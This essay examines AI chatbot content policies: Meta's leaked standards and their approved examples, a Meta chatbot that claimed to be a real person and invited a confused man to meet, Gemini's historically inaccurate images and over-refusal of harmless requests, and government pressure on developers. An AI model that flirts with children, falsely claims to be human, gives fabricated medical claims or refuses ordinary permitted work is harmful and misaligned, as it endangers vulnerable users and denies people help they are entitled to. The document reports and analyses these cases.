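For many prompts, Meta gave one sample answer it would accept and another it wouldn't. Mediaite's *Meta Updates AI After Bombshell Report Reveals ‘Sensual’ Chats with Kids* reproduces several of these pairs with Meta's reasons. The table describes some of the limits Meta set.

| Prompt | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A high school student starts a romantic role-play | A romantic scene with physical contact | A scene that refers to sex to come |
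| A request to argue that black people are less intelligent than white people | A paragraph that asserts this as fact | The same paragraph with a comparison to monkeys |
| An image of "kids fighting" | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |
| An image of a man disemboweling a woman | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |
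| An image of Taylor Swift topless, covering herself with her hands | Swift holding an enormous fish | The topless image |

The general rule on children allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one approved answer, the chatbot told a shirtless eight-year-old that the child's body was a masterpiece. However, a chatbot could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Because Meta had already allowed romantic conversations with children, a contractor had to decide whether an answer had become sexual, rather than whether it should be romantic at all.

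Meta banned hate speech but made an exception for "statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". The approved paragraph on race cited differences in average IQ scores and ended by calling its conclusion a fact. The rejected version was almost identical but included a comparison to monkeys. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* explains that this comparison broke the rules because Meta prohibited dehumanizing people.

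Facebook's moderation rulebook also relied on protected traits and banned dehumanizing comparisons. The chatbot standards are therefore good evidence that platform concepts passed into instructions for training a model. However, the same company wrote both documents, and the wording doesn't show that anyone copied a particular passage.

However, some of Meta's rules for the chatbot differed from its rules for users. Under the steps Facebook taught moderators in 2017, they would probably have removed the approved paragraph on race if a user had posted it, because it is a degrading generalization about a protected group. Horwitz gave an example in which the chatbot's rule was stricter. He was fairly sure that a user could post a fan-made picture of Taylor Swift with "enormous breasts", but Meta AI had to refuse to generate one.

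Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race. She said that producing such a passage is different from letting a user post it, though the legal consequences of that difference are unsettled.

Meta also let its chatbots write false statements if they acknowledged that the statements were untrue, such as an article claiming that a living British royal had chlamydia. It barred definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend", but let a chatbot claim that the standard treatment for stage 4 colon cancer was "poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". Meta acknowledged that the claim was false but allowed it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

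### Why drawing lines by example leads to such entries

Examples help a contractor most when they are close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. To show where that line is, someone at Meta had to write the worst answer the company would still accept and then a slightly worse one. The two paragraphs on race differ by a single sentence, so a contractor can see exactly what Meta bans and that it accepts everything else in the paragraph.

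Gillespie noted of Facebook's manuals that detailed rules look bad wherever a company draws its lines. That is a fair defense of some entries in Meta's chatbot standards. Meta had to decide, for example, how much violence to allow in a picture of children fighting.

But the method doesn't explain why Meta drew the line where it did. If Meta had banned all romantic talk with children, the example of a barely acceptable answer might have been a compliment on a school project. The permission for romantic conversations was also a general rule, which the examples only illustrated.

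The cancer entry suggests another cause, which is that Meta allowed any answer its rules didn't prohibit. Somebody apparently noticed that the answer was false, found no rule against false answers, and marked it acceptable. Facebook had applied the same default to users' posts, which is how black children ended up without protection in 2017. The default is reasonable for a platform, because the company would otherwise have to approve everything people say. It makes much less sense for a chatbot, because the company's own product writes every answer and a sick person may rely on it.

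The entries on children could have come about in the same way. Meta's chatbots flirted by design, teenagers could use them, and the listed prohibitions covered sexual acts. A writer who checked a student's romantic prompt against those prohibitions would have found nothing that ruled it out. This is a guess, but it fits the reason Meta gave for the entry on crystals.

Under such a default, anything the rules leave out is permitted. In *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025), Livia Garofalo, a researcher at Data & Society, pointed out that Meta did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Horwitz's other article showed what this could lead to in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had become confused after a stroke. He exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie",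 which told him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later.

A contractor who reviewed that conversation under Meta's standards would have found no rule against either the chatbot's claim to be human or its invitation. A rule against the claim might not have saved him, because models don't always follow their rules.

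### How the standards may have affected training

Horwitz called the standards an operational document and said Meta was using them to train the model, so they were probably a reward-setting policy. The public doesn't know how Meta turned verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" into changes in a model. Contractors might have applied the standards when labeling answers for a reward model. Meta might also have used them to train a filter that blocks bad answers, or only to check a finished model.

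The people who applied the standards are also only partly known. To review real conversations with its chatbots, Meta hired contractors through Alignerr and Outlier, two services that supply people to train AI. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that four of these contractors had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses in the chats. Outsiders can't tell whether the contractors worked from the leaked standards.

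The details of the standards matter because permitting a behavior can lead training to encourage it. In an invented example, a reward model that reflects what users enjoy gives a flirtatious reply to a teenager 1.5 points and a friendly, unromantic one 1.0. The developer subtracts 4 points from any answer that breaks its standards. If the standards accept flirting, both replies keep their scores, and training makes flirting more likely even though the developer never told the model to flirt. If they forbid it, the flirtatious reply falls to −2.5 and the friendly one scores higher.

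If contractors ranked answers against each other instead, the permission might have done less harm. A contractor could consider both replies acceptable and still prefer the friendly one, and the reward model would learn that preference.

Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's wish for people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If engagement affected the reward used in training, a standard that marked only the outer limit of acceptable responses would not have restricted engagement's influence within that limit. No published evidence shows whether engagement affected the reward.

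Meta's chatbots also broke the company's own standards. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that they engaged in graphic sexual role-play, available to users of all ages, that went well beyond what the leaked standards allowed. Stricter standards would have been better, but they would not have fixed the chatbots' failure to follow the lenient ones.

### Meta's reply

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it in early August, the company deleted the passages that let chatbots flirt and role-play romantically with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said those conversations should never have been allowed and called the entries "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also admitted Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

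Meta told Engadget that its policies banned content that sexualizes children and that, separate from those policies, teams had written "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" while thinking about hypothetical cases. Facebook made a similar distinction in 2018, when it answered a leak of moderators' training slides by pointing to its public rules.

The distinction may be accurate, but it isn't much of a defense. "Sexualize" is a vague word, and a contractor who has to apply it will look at the examples to see what Meta means. If an approved example has a chatbot romancing a high school student, the contractor will label that behavior as allowed. The approvals also make the claim of error harder to accept. The lawyers and the chief ethicist may not have read all 200 pages closely, in which case the entries could have been a real mistake, but the approval process gave children very little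 protection.

Meta deleted only some of the passages that had caused the outrage, and Stone said it had not revised the others that Reuters had raised. It kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage adults in romantic role-play. The company had no comment on the race example and declined to release the updated standards.

### Investigations and new rules for teenagers

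The day after the articles appeared, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a subcommittee investigation. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, and records showing who had decided to change the text, when, and why. On September 8, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, asked how Meta added examples to the standards, who approved the examples, and how developers used the document. Markey (2025) also asked whether Meta used the standards in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Full answers to both letters would settle most of what is unknown about the standards' role in training.

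Forty-four state attorneys general from both parties sent a warning letter to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots from several developers, and that a bipartisan group of senators had introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors.

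Meta also rewrote its instructions to contractors. These leaked too, and Business Insider published an excerpt, which Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarizes. The new guidelines still sorted content into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but they banned romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. They also banned advice to minors about intimate physical contact. Chatbots could still discuss abuse, so they would not automatically turn away a child who wanted to talk about it.

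The new rule is much easier to apply because a contractor now only has to judge whether the conversation is romantic and whether a minor is involved, rather than how sensual an answer is. Finding out the user's age is now the hard part, because people lie about it and models often can't infer it. Hawley had asked Meta what it did when it didn't know a user's age.

In January 2026 Meta suspended all teenage access to its AI companions until it had built a new version. According to Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, contractors for Meta posed as teenagers to test how the competing chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI responded to high-risk prompts.

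Almost all of these changes concerned minors. Robert Mahari of Stanford's Codex Center, one of the experts Hendrix consulted, had worried about this. Wongbandue was an adult, so an age limit would not have helped him. Mahari also doubted that a one-line disclaimer would do much when the chatbot could contradict it. Wongbandue's chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

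### What the New Mexico court filing added

The most important later evidence came from a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions. On January 26, 2026, a court filing made some of the company's internal messages public. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what employees wrote in early 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots:

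- In January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic chatbots with underage personas was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.
- In February, an employee reported that Zuckerberg also wanted to block those personas, and wanted no "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers.
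- A summary of a meeting on February 20 recorded Zuckerberg's view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship".
- In March, two employees wrote that colleagues were working on romance chatbots for users under 18, and that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also had doubts. He feared that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, and asked in an email whether Meta really wanted to be known for that.

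Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and correctly noted that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots for younger users. The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, only other people's accounts of what he wanted.

The messages still make it unlikely that the entries on children were a mistake. More than a year before the leak, employees were developing romance chatbots for minors, and the reported instruction was to block explicit conversations. The leaked standards similarly allowed romance but forbade descriptions of sex. The filing doesn't connect Zuckerberg's instructions to those entries, so the similarity only suggests a link.

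The appeal to "non-censorship" also came from the platform debate. A year later, Zuckerberg used similar language to justify loosening the rules on users' posts. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because a company that stops its chatbot from flirting with a 14-year-old isn't silencing anyone, as it is when it removes a user's post.

### Should companies publish these documents?

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the Reuters story grim, but he was also frustrated that the standards had been secret. Willison (2025) argued that such documents are "some of the best documentation out there" of how AI systems can be expected to behave. He found Meta's reasons for confidentiality understandable but still wanted developers to disclose more.

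His argument needs one qualification, because Meta's standards described the behavior the company would tolerate from its chatbots. A text like OpenAI's Model Spec is a better guide to what a developer is aiming for. But parents have more use for knowing the worst behavior a company will tolerate, which companies seldom volunteer. Neither kind of document shows how a model actually behaves, as the Journal's tests of Meta's chatbots made clear. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, therefore wanted a law requiring companies to publish the results of their safety tests on products for minors.

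The risk of evasion is a serious reason not to publish some entries. If a developer revealed which details its graders look for in a question about explosives, a user could leave those details out. This concern is weak for most of what leaked from Meta. The rule on race already allowed the chatbot to write a racist paragraph for anyone who asked, so users didn't need to know the rule to get one. The entries on children would have been far more useful to parents than to people looking for loopholes.

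Companies can also reasonably fear that readers will take an entry out of context and mistake a tolerated answer for a recommended one, though Horwitz reported Meta's caveat that acceptable answers weren't necessarily ideal. The other 200 pages might make the images of fights look more sensible, but it is hard to imagine a context that would excuse the entries on children, and Meta didn't offer one. Secrecy increases the risk of misreading, because a company can't choose which parts of a leaked document people see first.

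OpenAI, by contrast, published part of its guidelines for reviewers in February 2023 in response to complaints about political bias. It chose which part to publish, so readers learned nothing about the rules it preferred to keep private. Still, partial publication is clearly possible. Meta could release its general rules and most of its sample answers while withholding the answers on weapons. It did something similar in 2018, when it published its enforcement guidelines for users' posts.

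Outside readers would also catch mistakes that insiders miss or have stopped noticing. Three departments at Meta approved the entries on romance with children, and the company deleted those entries within two weeks of a reporter asking about them.

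## Government pressure on AI developers' policies

Critics accused Meta of letting its chatbots do too much, but eighteen months before that leak, Google had run into trouble for overcorrecting its model. In February 2024 it added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. Users soon found that it put non-white people in scenes where this was historically inaccurate, including, according to MobileSyrup, images of Nazi-era German soldiers and the American Founding Fathers. Google disabled the generation of images of people within about three weeks of launch.

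### Gemini's images and the charge of bias

Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and promised new product guidelines and more testing.

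Conservative critics thought the bias was deliberate. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described images that often downplayed or ignored white people. The critics were partly right, since showing a range of people by default is a value judgment, and the best-known examples all erred in the same direction. But probably no one at Google wanted Gemini to depict Nazis as multiracial.

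Willner, speaking a month later in the talk that Iyer published, treated the episode as a failure of classification. He thought Google had either written poor alignment instructions or clumsily changed users' requests before they reached the model. He couldn't tell which from outside the company, and Google's word "tuned" doesn't show which it was.

He also predicted that better rule-following would bring growing fights over values, and he saw the reaction to Gemini as an early sign of them. He expected lawmakers to try to dictate companies' exact moderation prompts and standards, which he thought was probably a bad idea. Sixteen months later, the US government took a step in that direction.

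### Congress, the "woke AI" order and the procurement guidance

Congress had begun by asking for records. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to request their communications with the Biden administration about restricting what AI models take in or produce. He said he was concerned that officials had pressed the companies to censor lawful speech, as Republicans believed they had done with social media. Jordan didn't ask the companies to change their models. But a request from a committee that can issue subpoenas still exerts some pressure, because a company considering a stricter rule has to expect Congress to read its emails about it.

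President Trump went further on July 23, 2025, with an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The description fits Gemini, though the order doesn't name it. The order attributes the changes to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, a more specific explanation than any Google had given in public.

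Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model gives truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the developer doesn't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

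In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing rules.

| Action | Whom it binds | What it requires | Reach into training and system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| House letters, March 2025 | Nobody, since they were requests | Records of past contacts with officials | None |
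| Executive order, July 2025 | Federal agencies, and vendors through contracts | Models developed under the two principles | Covers development, but lets vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or tests |
| Guidance, December 2025 | Federal agencies, and vendors through contracts | Contract terms and documents from vendors | Agencies may ask about both |

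Agencies don't have to ask for a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before the user's first message. They must request at least the usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, materials for users, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, what its filters block, how the model scored on bias tests, what training was done abroad, and what changes were made to comply with governments other than the US federal government, including American states.

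The guidance tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. An agency can cancel the contract of a vendor that won't fix a violation, and under the order it can bill the vendor for the cost of removing the model. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) included the principles in its purchasing instructions.

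The government has a fair case for rules like these, because it has to choose a model somehow and officials who use one to summarize history or science need accurate answers. The order also acknowledges that the government should hesitate before regulating how privately sold AI models work. But when Trump signed the order, he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on federal sales could also affect private users.

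The main objection is that the order isn't neutral itself. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of an ideology it calls destructive. Brookings contrasts this with President Biden's AI order, which had treated discrimination by AI systems as the danger. If a user asks why two groups have different rates of home ownership, a grader would have to decide whether an answer that cites research on discrimination is truth-seeking or ideological, and the order supports either reading. Vought's version of the neutrality principle drops "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas", which makes it more even-handed but vaguer.

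*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions, including system prompts, and found contradictory claims about how reliably such instructions control a model. Some studies found that stating values explicitly reduced unsafe answers. Others found that models did not follow the stated values, or followed built-in ones such as helpfulness more reliably than user-supplied ones. Officials who read a system prompt therefore learn what the developer intended but not necessarily how the model behaves. The paper warns that this could create a "false sense of control".

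### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The most serious confrontation so far began over a usage policy. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 Anthropic had also supplied them with Claude Gov, versions made for national security work. Anthropic let these customers use Claude for some purposes it forbade to others, such as offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

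In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI can do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. His argument is a serious one because voters can replace a government but not a company's policy staff.

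On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke a law that lets the government compel production of essential goods. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company that same day, and signed a formal designation on March 3.

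Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026) that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems. Nobody in the government had called Anthropic untrustworthy until the dispute became public. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Lin added that the department was free to buy from someone else.

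Anthropic lost the other case a month later. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

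Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. CCIA, a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling would make ordinary licensing terms risky for any company that sells to the military.

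The two rulings can stand together because they apply different laws. Katsas said he did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

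### From the contract to the training

The two bans that started the dispute were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude, and couldn't change or switch off a model the department was already running. Lin distinguished this usage policy from Anthropic's real-time safeguards and from its training, which shapes how the model behaves. On that view, a government could object to a company's terms without objecting to how the company trains its models.

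But the government shifted its argument from the contract to Anthropic's training of the model. In a court filing, its lawyers wrote that whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change the model before delivery to follow the company's own moral views. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by signing. The appeals court found the government's fear reasonable. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Katsas wrote that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch, he replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department can't use old versions forever.

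This reasoning could apply more easily to a policy on what a model is rewarded for than to a contract term. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A developer that rewards a model for refusing to choose targets literally does both. The court didn't decide such a case, and the department would still have to show a national security risk. But the judges gave little indication of the argument's limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every large language model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect.

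The ruling also gives developers an incentive to change how their models behave without disclosing it. Anthropic put its restrictions in a contract, where officials could read them and object. A company that wanted to avoid the same treatment could accept "all lawful uses" in its contract but train its model to be reluctant about some of them. It could also please the government by quietly removing a refusal from the model. The department tests new versions before it approves them, so it might catch refusals it doesn't want, but the public would have little chance of learning that a company had removed a refusal.

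### Pressure to restrict more

Other governments want AI developers to allow less. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

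If the accusations are true, the states have a strong reason to act, because parents can't inspect a model before their children use it. But hardly anyone sues over an unhelpful refusal, so a developer that sets training rewards with lawsuits in mind will tend to accept more unnecessary refusals, including to distressed people who need an answer. OpenAI could also satisfy a complaint about misleading claims by changing its advertising and warnings, without retraining its models.

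The European Union has chosen a narrower target, "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Its ban on them began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban is part of the EU's AI Act and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Warnings to users can't protect the person in the photograph, who never agreed to any terms and may not know that the app exists.

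Few people would defend the apps, but a general image model can do the same thing if its developer doesn't prevent it, and a cautious developer may also block medical pictures or swimwear advertisements. Facebook's moderators had similar trouble telling breastfeeding from other nudity. The ban at least covers a specific output, which a developer can test for much more easily than "ideological neutrality".

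A developer that changes a model to comply with the EU ban may also have to tell US agencies, which can ask vendors about changes made for foreign governments.

### Has any developer changed its models in response?

The clearest change in a model's behavior came when Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Google was responding to users and bad publicity. No government had ordered the change, and the order on "woke AI" came 17 months later.

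The American government did get one change as a customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. This was ordinary customer service, with no sign of a threat. The court's account doesn't establish whether Anthropic retrained the model, changed its instructions or gave the agency a different version.

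Anthropic conceded to pressure in its dispute with the Defense Department by offering to drop most of its contractual restrictions. Neither ruling shows that the company changed Claude's training as a result.

There is no public evidence that the July 2025 order, the December guidance or Jordan's letters changed how any developer trains a model. The attorneys general filed their suits less than two months ago and the European ban has applied for only a few days, so it is too early to judge their effects.

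This lack of evidence doesn't show that developers resisted. They may have judged that their models already met the principles, or changed their training for their own reasons. They may also have yielded to the pressure without disclosing it.

### Why a changed reward is hard to detect

An AI developer that changes the reward used to train a model may leave no public trace, because its published usage policy stays the same and each user sees only their own conversations. By contrast, when Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, outsiders compared the old and new texts within days. Even when Facebook made an unwritten exception for Trump, anyone could see that his post was still up.

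In a hypothetical case, a minister's office complains that a chatbot keeps bringing up a corruption inquiry. The developer changes its grader's criteria so that answers lose a point if they mention the inquiry when the user hasn't asked about it. A model trained with the new criteria mentions the inquiry in 50% of its short biographies of the minister, down from 60%. No single answer is false or obviously censored, and even the old model often left the inquiry out.

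An outsider could detect the change by asking both versions for the biography many times. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of answers needed from each version for an 80% chance of noticing is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here that is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 384 answers from each version. This is cheap for someone who already suspects that minister. Someone who doesn't know where to look might test 1,000 subjects, which would take 768,000 answers. Even if nothing had changed, about 50 of the subjects would cross the threshold by chance. The tester also needs access to the old version, which the developer may have retired.

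Finding a difference between versions still doesn't show what caused it. A new version usually comes with new training data, new graders and a new system prompt, and any of these could make biographies shorter or more polite. Developers also miss their own targets without outside interference, as OpenAI did in its tests against the Model Spec, so a few deliberate departures could easily be mistaken for ordinary errors. A model that loses points in training for mentioning one inquiry may also say less about other politicians, and the developer might not notice.

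The disclosures that the American guidance makes possible would help only a little. An agency that asked for the system prompt would not find the new line, because it is in the grader's criteria. Bias tests might detect the change if they happened to cover that minister. Agencies can ask what a developer changed for foreign or state governments, but the guidance doesn't suggest asking about changes the developer made to please federal officials.

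The best evidence would probably be the grader's old and new criteria and the company's internal messages about why someone edited them. Without those, a user who suspected official pressure would have a very weak case in court. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed even though they could point to particular posts that platforms had restricted. A user of the minister's chatbot couldn't point to any removed text, because the model would never have written it in the first place.

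## The Oversight Board and outside review of AI policies

Users who think Meta wrongly removed a post, or wrongly left one up, can eventually appeal to the Oversight Board, which hears cases from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board is the best-known attempt by a platform to let people outside the company overrule its moderation, so it is a natural model for outside review of AI developers' policies.

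### How the Board works

Meta pays for the Board through a trust, which it set up with $130 million before the Board began work in 2020. The trust makes it harder for Meta to withhold money after a ruling it dislikes, though Meta has since had to add more. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. The Board now selects new members itself, and the trustees formally appoint them. According to *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the co-chairs have also become managers of the company that runs the Board, so one group now oversees strategy, budget and operations.

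Users can ask the Board to take a case only after they lose an appeal to Meta. Meta can also refer cases itself. A committee of Board members picks a few cases that raise hard questions or affect many people, and a small panel decides each one. As Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains, the ruling on whether a post stays up binds Meta, but the Board's recommendations for changing the rules do not. Meta only has to answer them publicly.

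In 2022 users sent the Board nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it published about a dozen full decisions, or roughly one for every 100,000. It has since added a shorter procedure for cases where Meta admits a mistake, but nearly everyone who appeals still gets no ruling.

### From an appeal to a new rule

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second video of President Biden putting an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter. Someone had looped the footage so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly, and the caption called him a pedophile. The case then went through these steps:

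1. Another user reported the post, and Meta left it up.
2. That user appealed, and a moderator left it up again.
3. The user appealed to the Board, which took the case.
4. In February 2024 the Board agreed with Meta. The company's rule on manipulated media covered only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they hadn't said. This video involved no AI and showed something Biden hadn't done.
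5. The Board called the rule incoherent. It recommended that Meta cover false depictions of what people do, however someone made them, and rely mainly on labels instead of removal.
6. In April Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of material, and the labels appeared from May.

The binding part of this decision let the video stay up, but Meta also changed its policy for everyone in response to a recommendation it was free to ignore. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the labels among the changes Meta made in response to the Board's advice. Meta changed the wording from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that the label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched.

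### The Board's record

By the end of 2024 the Board had made 317 recommendations. It counts 74% of them as implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does. This count is generous, because work Meta was already doing is not evidence of the Board's influence, and a recommendation can stay in progress for years.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In an appendix, Meta gave the status of 89 that it was still tracking or had recently closed.

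| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

The table's 89 recommendations exclude most of the older ones, so they don't give an overall completion rate. But changes to the rules themselves appear to take longest, as Meta had completed six of the 43 policy recommendations, compared with half of those on transparency.

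The Board has also addressed the use of AI in moderation. In a 2024 paper, it argued that the benefits of generative AI should reach users outside English-speaking countries, and that users should know when a machine has made a decision about them. Meta's employees now complain that its AI moderation does worst in languages other than English, which supports the Board's concern about users outside English-speaking countries.

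The move to language models may make the Board's few cases more informative, because one well-chosen case could reveal a misreading that a model has repeated on thousands of posts.

### Coverage, dependence and legalism

Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast conversation with Sullivan and Ravi Iyer, joked about how tiny a share of cases the Board reviews. He thought such procedures gave an "illusion of greater due process". The criticism is fair if the Board's purpose is to correct individual mistakes. It is weaker if the purpose is to find bad rules, because the Board needs only one good case to identify each one.

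The Board's dependence on Meta is a more serious weakness. Meta funds the Board, decides which recommendations to adopt, and can rewrite a policy without asking the Board, as it did in January 2025 when it loosened its rules on hate speech. Three months later the Board criticized Meta, as it had over cross-check, this time for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but it couldn't restore the old rules.

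Another criticism concerns the whole idea of running moderation like a court. *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (Roth, 2023) draws on Roth's time leading trust and safety at Twitter. In September 2019, the model Chrissy Teigen called President Trump a crude three-word name, and the White House asked Twitter to remove the tweet. Under Twitter's internal "three-insult rule", moderators acted only after several mild insults, so staff debated whether the phrase contained three insults or one noun with two modifiers. Roth diagrammed the phrase and concluded that it was one insult. The tweet stayed up, partly because Twitter also tolerated harsh criticism of public figures.

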